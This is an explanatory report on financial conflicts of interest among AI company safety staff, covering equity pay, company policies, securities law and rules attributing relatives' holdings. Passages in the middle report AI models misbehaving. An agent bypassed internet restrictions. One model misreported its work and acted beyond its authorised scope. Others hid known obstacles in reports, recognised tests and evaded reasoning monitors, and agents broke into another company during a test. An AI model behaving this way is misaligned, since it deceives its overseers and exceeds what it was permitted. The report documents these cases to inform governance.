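# Financial Disclosure by AI Company Staff Who Make Safety Decisions, and Interests Held Through Relatives, Companies and Trusts

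## Financial interests and safety decisions at AI companies

AI companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, test each new model for dangers before they offer it to customers. Staff then judge the results. Their choices about a model's risk are safety decisions: whether to train it, release it, restrict it or pause work on it, and how to report its dangers. Many of these staff own shares in their employer, and some own shares in its suppliers, customers or competitors. They can therefore lose money if they decide to delay a model.

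Financial disclosure is one answer to this problem. A declarant, the person who must report financial interests, lists them for an employer, a regulator or the public, who can then ask whether the declarant should make a given decision. Governments, banks and medical journals have long required such lists, which vary considerably in what they cover. An individual declaration covers only what the declarant holds in his or her own name, so even a truthful one omits interests held through a proxy. A proxy is a relative, associate, company, fund or trust that holds an interest the declarant benefits from or controls. (A voting proxy, the legal authority to vote shares that someone else owns, is a different thing.)

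### Interest, decision, influence and harm

The US National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of a 2009 report on doctors and drug companies, defines a conflict of interest as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgment about a primary one. In this technical sense the term describes a situation, although in ordinary speech it is close to an accusation. The primary interest is the purpose of the work. For a doctor, that is the patient's welfare; for a safety lead at an AI company, it would be the protection of people the model might hurt. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends or family. The National Academies regard most of these as legitimate within limits. They concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and regulate,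 and do not claim that it corrupts more than ambition does.

A conflict of interest requires only an interest, such as a shareholding, and a decision, such as whether to release a model. The National Academies therefore hold that a conflict exists whether or not the interest influenced how the person weighed the evidence. Harm to other people is also a separate matter. A safety lead with shares may approve a model that a lead without shares would also have approved. A lead who was influenced by their shares may, by luck, cause no harm, while a lead who has none may approve a dangerous model by mistake.

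The National Academies give several reasons not to look for influence directly or judge people by their decisions, though either might seem fairer. Outsiders can rarely establish a motive, since professional work consists of many small judgments with several considerations behind each, and a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. The person's own assurance is little help, because people can be influenced without noticing it. Most of those affected by a decision cannot assess its quality, and the few who can may manage it only after the damage has occurred. This last problem matters more for AI models than for most drugs, because the developer holds most of the test results and outsiders may first learn of a bad decision from its consequences.

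Even a complete list of shareholdings would leave out some reasons why a safety decision might go wrong, such as staff members' attachment to a system they helped build. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, an essay he wrote after three years on OpenAI's Alignment and Superalignment teams, William Saunders doubts that people who have put great time and energy into building a system and making it safe can think critically about its dangers.

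### Four responses

A person who discloses a financial interest keeps both the interest and their role in the decision. Disclosure therefore makes a difference only if someone who reads it has the power to act and uses it. A person who recuses themselves because of a conflict of interest keeps their shares but withdraws from the decision. A person who divests disposes of the interest that causes the conflict and may then decide as before. The remaining option is to transfer the decision to someone without a stake, such as an outside body or a director who owns no shares.

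On a hospital committee, recusal often has the same effect as transferring the decision to people without a conflict. If one member steps aside because of a consulting fee from a drug company, colleagues who have no such fee decide. At an AI company that pays most of its staff in shares, the colleagues who remain own the same kind of shares as the person who stepped aside. Recusal can deal with a stake peculiar to one person, such as one in a chip supplier, but it does very little about equity in the employer. Saunders asks, as a minimum, that people without a conflict of interest take part in any decision that carries a risk of disaster, and that the decision never rest only with people who have vast amounts of money or power at stake. Recusal alone would not meet these conditions, because they require the decision to be transferred at least in part.

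Selling employer equity may remove the interest only temporarily. A safety lead who sells every share in March will own new ones in June if the employer keeps paying in shares. To remove the interest for good, the company would have to change how it pays such staff. People disagree about whether these staff should hold equity at all.

### How staff come to own shares

Technology companies in the United States commonly pay staff a salary and an equity grant, the two main forms of which are stock options and restricted stock units. A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed on the day of the grant, so it has value only to the extent that the share price rises above that fixed price. A restricted stock unit is a promise to deliver a share, so it has value at any share price above zero.

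The grant vests, meaning that the employee earns it in instalments, typically over about four years and often with nothing until the first year is complete. Someone who leaves early forfeits the unvested part. An employee who is two years into a four-year grant therefore has a financial interest both in the shares already earned and in the unvested shares, which depend on staying employed there. A lead who expects that an unwelcome recommendation could end in dismissal would have the unvested shares to lose, even if the recommendation did not affect the share price.

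Vested shares normally belong to the employee, but a company may still have some control over them. Saunders alleges that OpenAI gave departing employees agreements under which they could lose vested equity worth millions of dollars if they said anything negative about the company, and that it kept those agreements secret from current staff. He says the company could therefore have dismissed a dissenting member of its internal safety advisory group and then pressured that person into silence. Saunders acknowledges that OpenAI has since taken steps to undo these terms, but says it did so only after the matter became public and pressure grew inside and outside the company.

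Shares in a private company are hard to sell because they don't trade on an exchange and the company usually has to approve any transfer. Large AI companies therefore organise sales, often called tender offers, in which investors or the company itself buy shares from staff during a fixed period at a fixed price. Between these sales, the price is an estimate, generally taken from the last funding round. After a stock market listing, staff can sell on ordinary trading days once any initial ban on sales has expired. In November 2026, Anthropic was days away from its market debut, while OpenAI had postponed its own listing to the following year and was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

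These details are relevant because of timing. If a company plans a sale of staff shares for October, a safety decision in September can affect the price at which the people who made it sell their shares. If they make the decision in November and there is no further sale for a year, it affects only the paper value of their shares, which may well recover before the next sale.

Staff also hold investments outside the company. Their pension and index funds almost always include large chip makers and cloud providers. People who moved from another technology firm may have kept its shares. Some invest in young companies founded by former colleagues, and some of those companies will be customers of the employer. Others put money into venture funds, where they do not choose the individual holdings. Private companies do not usually publish what their staff own, so outsiders cannot tell how common each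 kind of investment is. A stake in a data-centre supplier gains value when the employer trains more and larger models, whereas a stake in a competitor may gain value when the employer delays a model. Holdings also vary greatly in size, and founders such as Greg Brockman of OpenAI or those of Anthropic have far more at stake than a salaried safety lead.

### Where staff make safety decisions

Safety decisions begin well before release, when a company decides whether its own engineers may use a new model and under what controls. Someone must judge whether those controls are enough. Before widening internal use of its GPT-6.2 Astra model in Codex, its programming tool, OpenAI assessed the model's behaviour, improved the isolation of its research environments and built a central system, Control Room, that monitors the model's tasks and can stop them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2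 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

Staff must also decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, which in practice means weighing test results that disagree. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, sorts a model's capabilities in certain dangerous fields into levels, the top two being High and Critical. OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at Critical for cybersecurity and at High both for biology and chemistry and for self-improvement, meaning the ability to help develop better AI. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi reviews the biological tests: OpenAI's own showed a slight regression at one level and small progress at the next, the outside firm Sequitur Research found large improvements, and another evaluator, SecureBio, found some of each. He doubts that the model belongs at Critical in biology, but he is not confident about this. When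 informed people can be this unsure, a decision-maker who owns shares could lean towards the answer that costs the company less without saying anything false.

Internal advisory groups turn such findings into a recommendation. Saunders took part in discussions of the first draft of OpenAI's framework. He was disturbed that the draft left open whether the company would release a model it knew to be at Critical, and he recalls a senior executive asking, in effect, whether he couldn't imagine wanting to release one. He and several others argued for a commitment to hold back High and Critical models unless the company could reduce the risk, and he credits OpenAI with adopting it. He still worried that the chief executive was the main decision-maker and could override the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI has since revised the framework, so this is evidence only about the early rules. But where an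 executive can override an advisory group, a disclosure rule that covers only the group would miss the person whose interest matters most.

The most visible safety decision is whether to approve a release, and it is seldom a plain yes or no. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra despite the Critical rating, with what it called its strongest safeguards yet, so the question was whether those safeguards were enough. Companies can also restrict what a released model does. For the earlier GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that access to the most advanced cybersecurity functions would go at first to a group of testers. It tightened the default limits further for GPT-6.2 because the new model was better at exploiting software flaws. Infobae reports that in an internal test on recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its own choosing in 53.5% of attempts, against 31.5%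 for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI conceded that the limits obstruct some legitimate research and make the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work, which is a commercial sacrifice for a company that sells access to its models.

The company then chooses what to tell the public, chiefly in a system card, where it reports how it tested a model and what it found. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes sections on obedience to restrictions and deception of users, and it reports alignment tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. The developer still makes most of the choices about tests and wording. Thezvi reports that OpenAI edited its wording about self-improvement on the day it launched GPT-6.2, from roughly "this is coming" to roughly "this might someday happen". He thought the difference minor, but it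 shows that staff were still deciding how to describe a risk as the model was being released.

Finally, a company can pause training. OpenAI briefly did so for its most capable systems in September 2026, after an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) bypassed its internet restrictions and asked a public chatbot questions. Bloomberg reports that training resumed only after OpenAI cut off the models' internet access.

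### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

A few days after that pause, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a separate decision that shows how much a company can give up for safety. The model was to succeed GPT-6 Astra, which had come out only weeks earlier. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, relaying an account in *The Wall Street Journal*, describes a model that wrote better than its predecessors and was more able to finish demanding tasks without human help.

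Internal tests showed that GPT-6.1 Astra had become less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It had also become worse at staying within its authorised scope. It went ahead with tasks without asking the user first, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. OpenAI had just advertised staying within scope as a strength of GPT-6 Astra, whose safety overview presented it as better in this respect than an earlier model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off in which a model that keeps within its limits may give up too readily when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on this "laziness" but got worse on the rest. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, which draws on Reuters, adds that OpenAI confirmed the decision on a Monday and gave no new date.

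When OpenAI cancelled its next model over safety, it gave up a stronger product in a market where it competes closely with Anthropic. It did so one day before its annual developer conference, where it had presented new models in earlier years. Reporter.gr calls it rare for a major developer to abandon a release over safety. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that OpenAI hoped to build later models on the same base, so some of the investment was not lost. The dollar cost of the decision is unclear, and OpenAI's shares had no daily price that could have reflected the news.

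Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, together with a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI reported that both performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a page headed "Blocker Deception", and the company said publicly that it was investigating the causes. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when someone was testing it, and in some tests it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading the monitors that read its written reasoning.

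OpenAI dropped one model in September partly because it misreported its work, and in November released another with a related fault. An outsider cannot tell whether the company lowered its standard. The fault may have been much smaller in the second model, and the September model's other problem, acting beyond its authorisation, may have gone. Conflict of interest rules exist for decisions like this one, where the call is close, one choice would cost the company a lot of money, and the company controls most of the evidence.

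The September decision shows that a company with many shareholders on its staff can turn down a release that it wanted, but it does not prove that those shareholders put safety first. Releasing the model might have cost OpenAI more than shelving it. Hundreds of the company's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test that summer, Florida's attorney general had been suing OpenAI since June, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue agents. A person who cared only about the share price could have voted to shelve the model. Press accounts attribute the decision to the company and quote Jain as the person who explained it, so it is unclear who took part and what each of them stood to lose.

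### A safety lead's shares, in round numbers

An invented case can supply what the real one lacks. Suppose that a safety lead earns a salary of $400,000 a year and owns 20,000 vested shares in the company, each worth $500. The holding is worth $10 million. Shortly before a release, a test reveals a fault, and the lead must recommend either release or delay. Suppose also that a delay would lower the share price by 3%, from $500 to $485. The lead's loss is

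20,000 × $500 × 0.03 = $300,000.

That is 3% of the holding and equal to nine months' salary. It is a loss on paper until the lead sells. The delay costs the lead nothing if the price recovers before the next organised sale, but the lead takes the loss on every share sold if that sale falls in the following month.

Options would strengthen the effect. If the lead held 20,000 options with a purchase price of $400, each would be worth $100 if exercised immediately, and the whole holding would be worth $2 million. The same fall of $15 a share would again cost the lead $300,000, but this would be 15% of the holding.

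Release carries a financial risk too, and the example should include it. Let *d* be the fall in the share price from a delay, *p* the probability that the fault causes a public disaster if the company releases the model now, and *h* the fall in the share price after such a disaster. Assume that a delay would remove the fault completely. On money alone, the lead does better from release whenever

*p* × *h* < *d*.

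With *d* at 3% and *h* at 30%, the break-even probability is 10%. A lead who considered only the share price would release the model at any lower risk. Even if the disaster wiped out the company's entire value, making *h* 100%, the break-even probability would be 3%. For comparison, Saunders, discussing the first nuclear test, thinks a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending all life would likely have been too high, and 3% is thirty times that. Shares do give the lead a financial reason to avoid disasters, but that reason reflects only the company's own losses, because a share price cannot fall below zero however many other people are hurt.

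Now let the lead give all 20,000 shares to a spouse, with whom the lead shares a home and a bank account.

| | Lead owns the shares | Spouse owns the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in the lead's name | 20,000 | 0 |
| Shares in the spouse's name | 0 | 20,000 |
| Household's loss if the price falls 3% | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Company shares on the lead's individual declaration | 20,000 | None |

The household's financial exposure is the same as before the transfer, but the lead's declaration is now empty. If the form covers only holdings in the lead's own name, the lead has answered truthfully and broken no rule. The transfer doesn't show whether the shares influence the lead's recommendation, since the couple may have made it for tax or inheritance reasons. But a colleague who reads the form now has no reason to ask for a recusal. An attribution rule, which treats another person's or entity's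 holding as the declarant's own, would require the lead to declare the 20,000 shares.

The example assumes that the couple pool their money. If they kept their finances separate, the lead's own loss would be smaller, though few people are indifferent to $300,000 of a spouse's wealth. The example also makes the individual declaration look more effective than it would be if the shares were in another company. A private company normally keeps a register of its own shareholders and has to approve transfers, so the employer could find the spouse's name there. If the shares were in a chip supplier, the employer would have no such register to check.

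## Which staff must declare, and to whom

An employer will normally learn of a safety lead's shares in a chip supplier only if the lead reports them. The duty to report can come from the employer's policy or from securities law. Company policies cover the most people, but the declarations stay inside the company, and some companies keep the policy itself private. Securities law requires public declarations, but mainly from directors, senior executives and large shareholders. The new AI rules in California, New York and the European Union regulate the developer and do not require its employees to declare their investments.

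### Company policies

OpenAI has had a conflict of interest policy since at least 2024, but the public cannot read it. The evidence for it comes from the company's Raising Concerns Policy, which explains to staff how to report misconduct. The October 2024 version lists violations of the Conflict of Interest Policy among the matters that staff might report (OpenAI, 2024). The version of 12 January 2026 no longer names that policy. It gives "self-dealing, undisclosed activities, or relationships" as examples of misconduct (OpenAI, 2026). The word "undisclosed" implies that staff have to disclose something, but the list doesn't specify whether that includes shares in a supplier or a spouse's shares, or whether staff must report every year or only when a conflict arises.

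OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy applies to everyone who works for the company, including interns and contractors. They can report concerns to a manager, the legal team or the Compliance team, or through an anonymous reporting line. But a duty to report colleagues' conduct is different from a duty to declare one's own financial interests, because colleagues cannot report a safety lead's investment if they don't know about it.

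OpenAI also handles conflicts differently depending on the type of report. When it published the revised policy, OpenAI explained that it checks for conflicts of interest in misconduct cases before assigning the report to a team, and that some cases may also go to the board's audit committee. When someone raises an AI safety concern, the Compliance team consults subject experts and may pass the matter to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The written procedure includes no conflict check here, although the experts and leaders may own shares that would lose value if they agreed with the concern. OpenAI explains that this process is not a formal investigation and is meant to establish whether the right people are deciding with enough information. The company may still check for conflicts under its unpublished policy.

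OpenAI used to promise in its nonprofit tax filings that the public could see its governing documents, financial statements and conflict of interest rules. By early 2024 it had dropped that promise, according to an article excerpted in OODA Loop's *OpenAI quietly scrapped a promise to disclose key documents to the public*. The board had recently dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then reinstated him under pressure, and the conflict of interest rules could have shown how much power the new directors had over his outside investments. Later that year Senator Warren and Representative Trahan wrote to Altman to ask about OpenAI's protections against conflicts of interest. The company tightened its policies after the crisis but never made the details public, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), which relays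 *The Wall Street Journal*.

A company can publish its conflict-of-interest rules and keep employees' declarations confidential, as Google does. Its public Code of Conduct defines a conflict of interest as a situation in which competing loyalties could lead an employee to pursue a personal benefit at the expense of Google or its users. Under the code, employees should avoid investments in competitors and business partners that would create such a conflict. To judge whether an investment would do so, they consider how far their job overlaps with the other company's business, how large the investment is relative to their wealth, and how much control it gives them. A stake in a broad venture fund is generally acceptable unless the employee controls what the fund buys. Anyone who may have a conflict must review it with their manager and the company's ethics and compliance staff.

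Google's code therefore leaves employees to judge for themselves whether they have something to declare. A researcher who believes that a stake in a data-centre supplier has no bearing on model testing may never mention it, and nobody at Google need find out. The code also barely covers Google shares. Its investment guidance concerns other companies, because a firm writes such rules mainly to protect itself from divided loyalty, and it sees an employee who owns its shares as having interests aligned with its own. Because Google's definition mentions users, it could in principle cover a safety decision swayed by Google's own share price, but it would be hard to read the investment guidance that way.

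Meta also publishes a code of conduct that covers conflicts of interest. Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, appear to have published no comparable policy for their staff while they were private companies. A company's openness about whistleblowing is a poor guide to its openness about conflicts of interest. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared seven developers' disclosures about their whistleblowing policies. Only OpenAI had made its full policy public. xAI had answered all 16 of the institute's questions, while Anthropic, Google and Meta had published only fragments of their policies. Yet Google and Meta publish their conflict-of-interest rules, while OpenAI withholds its own.

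A developer could also put the duty to declare in its safety framework, which governs safety decisions directly. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 gives roles to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership and a board committee, but does not require them to declare financial interests. Google's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 has no such requirement either. Anthropic came closer when it introduced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. It said that the outside experts who review its risk reports should be free of major conflicts of interest, but it set no matching condition for the employees who write the reports. Staff who apply these frameworks remain subject to their employer's general conflict policy.

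### What a stock market listing adds

Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed to list its shares on Nasdaq. They have traded there since 19 November, after an offering at $83 a share, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). As a company listed in the United States, Anthropic now has to follow several rules on the financial interests of its people, and these rules vary widely in whom they cover.

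| Rule | Who is covered | What triggers a declaration | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership tables in the prospectus and in yearly filings | Directors, the best-paid executive officers, holders of more than 5% of a class of voting shares and, in a prospectus, anyone selling shares in the offering | The filing itself | The public |
| Insider reports under Section 16 of the Securities Exchange Act | Directors, officers and holders of more than 10% of a class of shares | Joining the group, then most trades in the company's shares, usually within two business days | The public |
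| Disclosure of related-person transactions | Related persons: directors, executive officers, large shareholders and their immediate families | A deal with the company worth more than $120,000 in which the person has a material interest | The public |
| Nasdaq's code of conduct rule | All directors, officers and employees | Whatever the company's code lays down | The code is public; declarations go to the company |

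Only the Nasdaq rule applies to ordinary staff. It requires Anthropic to have a public code that covers conflicts of interest, but it does not apply to OpenAI while OpenAI is private. Nasdaq lets each company decide most of its code's content, so Anthropic could adopt one like Google's, which relies on employees to recognise their own conflicts. If a company excuses a director or executive officer from the code, the board must approve the waiver and the company must disclose it, but a manager can excuse a researcher without telling shareholders.

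The prospectus is very detailed about senior people. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, received 1,717,000 restricted stock units in June 2025, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that they could vest only once the registration for the listing took effect. They were worth about $30.3 million at the end of 2025, at $17.66 a share, and would be worth $142.5 million at the offering price. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, received 14 million options priced at $1.30 each when he was hired in 2024, and about 8.2 million of them could not yet be exercised at the end of 2025. An outsider can therefore see what these two executives stood to gain from the listing, and how much of that depended on their staying at the company.

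A companion article under the same heading, Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, lists the holdings of all seven co-founders at the end of September 2026, each between 241 million and 246 million shares. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, held 242.4 million shares, worth about $20.1 billion at the offering price. Anthropic named him its Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, which put him in charge of applying its safety policy. The 3% fall that cost the hypothetical safety lead $300,000 would cost Kaplan about $600 million on paper if he kept all his shares.

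Another co-founder, Christopher Olah, researches how neural networks work internally. Mint's *IPO* lists him as a member of the technical staff with 242.9 million shares. His stake is public because he is one of the seven founders, who sold shares in the offering and together control a company that holds 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A colleague with the same title who owned a million shares, worth $83 million, would appear in the prospectus only if they sold some in the offering.

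That colleague would not have to file insider reports either. Under the Section 16 rules, an officer is the president, the chief financial or accounting officer, a vice-president in charge of a principal business unit, division or function, or anyone else who makes policy for the company. People who run dangerous-capability tests, sit on an internal advisory group or draft a system card do not normally fit that description. Even the head of a laboratory may not fit it. In 2025 Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not list Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, among its executive officers.

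It is less clear whether a head of safety counts as an officer. At a company that says its models could kill people on a huge scale, safety is arguably a principal function, and whoever runs it arguably makes policy. A board could designate that person an officer without any change in the law. But boards have reasons to designate few officers, because officers must also hand over to the company any profit they make by buying and selling its shares within six months.

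The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee made up of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. As directors, both must disclose their Anthropic shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees who elect a majority of the board as "financially disinterested". But a safety committee depends on employees to decide which results to bring to it and how serious they are, and those employees make no public declaration of their interests.

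This gap exists because securities law is meant to protect investors. Investors want to know whether executives are selling shares or steering the company's money to relatives, and have less use for the holdings of a biologist on the testing team. The same purpose limits what the covered people disclose. Insider reports and ownership tables concern shares in the company itself, so they would not show any large stake an Anthropic director held in a chip maker. A related-person disclosure might, but only if the chip maker did business with Anthropic and the director had a material interest in the deal.

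Boards of listed companies typically bar top executives from taking significant stakes in other ventures, according to *Sam Altman’s side hustles blur the line*, a *Wall Street Journal* report syndicated in Mint. This custom applies to the most senior executives, so it does little to limit a safety lead's investments.

### AI laws and codes

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model and notify the state of serious incidents. The framework must describe the internal governance that ensures the company follows it. A developer could describe a conflict of interest rule there, but the act does not require one.

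SB 53 defines a "covered employee" as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which is close to a legal definition of safety staff. The act protects these employees from retaliation when they report certain dangers or violations, and requires large developers to offer them an anonymous internal channel. Officers and directors receive regular updates on the reports, but the company must not update an officer or director on a report that accuses them of wrongdoing. This exception would not exclude a director whose only connection with the report was a large shareholding. A disclosure duty could use the act's definition to specify which employees it applies to, which removes one practical objection to such a duty.

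New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the Californian model in regulating what developers publish and report. It does not require individual safety staff to declare their investments.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, goes further in principle. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Under that chapter, companies promise to promote a healthy risk culture. One indicator of this is that the staff who assess severe risks have enough independence, and the right incentives, to judge them without bias. A company that took this seriously would have to consider how it pays those staff, and might well ask what else they own. But the code does not require staff to declare their interests,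 so a signatory can cite other indicators instead, such as separate reporting lines or staff surveys.

In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers speak out, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that recent dismissals at OpenAI show the danger of letting companies supervise themselves. OpenAI's published policy prohibits retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith. The dispute is relevant to disclosure because only the employer reads an internal declaration or complaint, and the employer may prefer not to act on it.

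Rules on an external auditor's independence concern the auditor's own ties to the developer, such as shares or other paid work. They can make the audit more trustworthy, but they don't reveal the financial interests of the employee who chose the tests or the executive who approved the release. An auditor could examine staff interests too, but only if the terms of the audit included them and the company had collected the declarations.

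### Two policies from outside the developers

Organisations that evaluate or fund AI work have gone further in their written policies. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) automatically excludes anyone considered to have a financial interest in an organisation from Apollo's evaluation of it. Apollo also refuses work where its pay depends on the result, and outside its evaluation contracts it takes no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

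A developer that pays most of its staff in shares could not copy Apollo's recusal rule without changing it. Apollo's own position also has a weakness. It generally asks the companies it evaluates to pay a market rate, and an evaluator that depends on repeat business has a reason to keep its clients happy. The published norms are brief and leave open who decides that someone has a financial interest, how Apollo finds out about it, and whether a partner's shares count.

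Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has published a fuller summary of its policy. The policy applies to all staff, but grant investigators, who examine and recommend possible grants, must each also keep a list of relationships and financial interests that might conflict with their work and update it at least once a year. They must list family, romantic partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and anyone who supports them financially, if there could be an overlap with their grants.

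The lists are not public. The legal team reviews each one and, in consultation with the leadership, identifies the conflicts that require action. The mildest step is to tell the other people who must approve the grant. For a more serious conflict, an independent reviewer may assess the grant or the investigator may withdraw. At the start of each investigation, the investigator must make sure their manager and the other approvers know about any conflict.

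This arrangement depends less on the declarant's judgment than Google's does. An investigator makes the list before any particular grant is at issue, and a lawyer decides which entries matter. To encourage staff to disclose too much rather than too little, the organisation promises never to hold over-disclosure against them, but it may treat a failure to disclose as a performance problem. Under separate rules on investments, staff may not trade in companies on a restricted list or trade on confidential information. The guidance on personal investments covers individual shares and bets on prediction markets, but not index or mutual funds.

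Like safety staff, grant investigators weigh uncertain evidence and make recommendations on which a great deal of money may depend. The published summary is clearer about which people they must list than about which holdings. An investigator whose husband runs a company that receives grants clearly has to list him. If he only owns shares in such a company, the investigator has to decide whether those shares count as "financial interests" that belong on the list.

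## When a relative's, company's or trust's holdings count as one's own

An attribution rule sets out when someone else's holdings count as one's own. If a disclosure policy had one, a grant investigator whose husband owns shares in a grant recipient would know whether to list them. Congress and US federal agencies have written many such rules for officials, company insiders, auditors and medical researchers. They had to decide which relatives count and how to treat shares that belong to a company, fund or trust, and an AI company would face the same questions. Their answers differ widely because each rule has its own purpose.

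Two of the main rules apply to federal officials. 18 U.S.C. § 208 makes it a crime for an executive branch official to take part in a government matter in which the official has a financial interest. Office of Government Ethics (OGE) Form 278e is the public report in which senior officials list their assets each year. Four more rules come from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. Item 404 of Regulation S-K covers a company's dealings with related persons, Rule 16a-1 governs what goes into insider reports, Rule 13d-3 determines who counts as the owner of a large block of shares, and Rule 2-01 covers when an auditor is independent of a client. 42 CFR Part 50 applies to researchers who receive grants from the US Public Health Service.

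### Gain and control

Rules 16a-1 and 13d-3 define "beneficial owner" in conflicting ways, the first by potential gain and the second by control. Under the 2012 Code of Federal Regulations text of Rule 16a-1, insiders must report shares in which they have or share a "pecuniary interest", meaning the opportunity to profit, directly or indirectly, from a transaction in them. Rule 13d-3 covers anyone who has or shares the power to vote or sell a share, or to direct someone else to do so, according to eCFR's continuously updated *Determination of beneficial owner*.

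Suppose a safety lead's wife owns 10,000 shares in a chip maker, and only she can vote or sell them. The shares count as the lead's under the gain test, because the couple pool their money, but not under the control test. Now suppose a former colleague gives the lead a proxy to vote another 10,000 shares but keeps the dividends and any profit from a sale. Those shares count as the lead's under the control test but not under the gain test.

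The rules also treat options differently. Rule 13d-3 counts an option only if its holder can exercise it within sixty days, whereas Rule 16a-1 includes options "whether or not presently exercisable". Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, held options at the end of 2025 that he could not yet exercise. Rule 13d-3 would have excluded any that he could not exercise within sixty days, while Rule 16a-1 would normally have included them all.

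Insider reporting uses both tests. The control test determines whether a shareholder has more than 10% of a class of shares and must therefore file. The gain test then determines which shares the report must include. Someone who votes 12% of a company's shares on behalf of others, and earns nothing from them, could have to file a report that lists no shares.

The gain test suits safety decisions better than the control test. The control test exists largely to warn investors that somebody may be gathering enough votes to take over a company, so it doesn't need to cover who receives the dividends. But a lead who votes a friend's shares and gets nothing in return is no richer when the company releases a model. Control still matters, since a person who controls an asset knows what it is and may be able to decide who benefits from it. A person who gains from an asset without controlling it may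 not know that it exists. The usual example is an investor in a large pension fund, and several rules exclude such holdings for this reason.

Neither test works well for relatives with money of their own. A lead whose brother has put his savings into a rival company doesn't profit from those shares or control them, but may still find it hard to make a decision that would ruin the brother. Lawmakers therefore list relatives whose interests count because of the relationship alone.

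### Which relatives count

The lists vary in length, and a shared home matters under some rules but not others.

| Rule | Relatives whose interests count | Effect of a shared home |
|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. § 208 | Spouse and minor child | None |
| Form 278e | Spouse and dependent child | Can make a child under 21 a dependant |
| Item 404 | Spouse, children, parents, siblings, step-parents, stepchildren and close in-laws | Adds anyone else in the home except tenants and employees |
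| Rule 16a-1 | The same relatives, plus grandparents and grandchildren | Generally necessary |
| Rule 13d-3 | Nobody on the strength of a family tie alone | None |
| Rule 2-01 | Spouse or equivalent and dependants; for large stakes, also parents, other children and siblings | None |
| 42 CFR Part 50 | Spouse and dependent children | None |

Section 208 covers few relatives but extends to people and organisations outside the family. An unmarried partner, a parent or an adult child does not count. The statutory text on the ethics website of NIH, the US medical research agency, also requires officials to consider the interests of a general partner, of any organisation they serve as officer, director, trustee or employee, and of anyone with whom they are negotiating about a job. Under the same rule, a lead who was interviewing at a rival would have a conflict even without owning shares. The prohibition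 applies only if the official knows of the interest.

Form 278e covers the official, the spouse and dependent children, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Assets and Conflict of Interest Regulation in the Executive Branch*. A dependent child is an unmarried child under 21 who lives with the official, or one who is a dependant for tax purposes. The form's coverage does not quite match that of section 208. If a 19-year-old who lives at home owns chip shares, they belong on the parent's form, but they do not bar the parent from decisions about chip makers. If a 16-year-old who lives with the other parent owns the shares, they may bar the official from a decision without appearing on the form.

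eCFR's *Transactions with related persons, promoters and certain control persons* sets out Item 404's much longer list. It includes a director's brother, even if the two haven't spoken for years. It also includes everyone who lives in the director's household except tenants and employees, so an unmarried partner who lives there counts. Divorce ends a family connection for this purpose. SEC staff guidance gives the example of a man who no longer counts as a director's son-in-law after divorcing the director's daughter.

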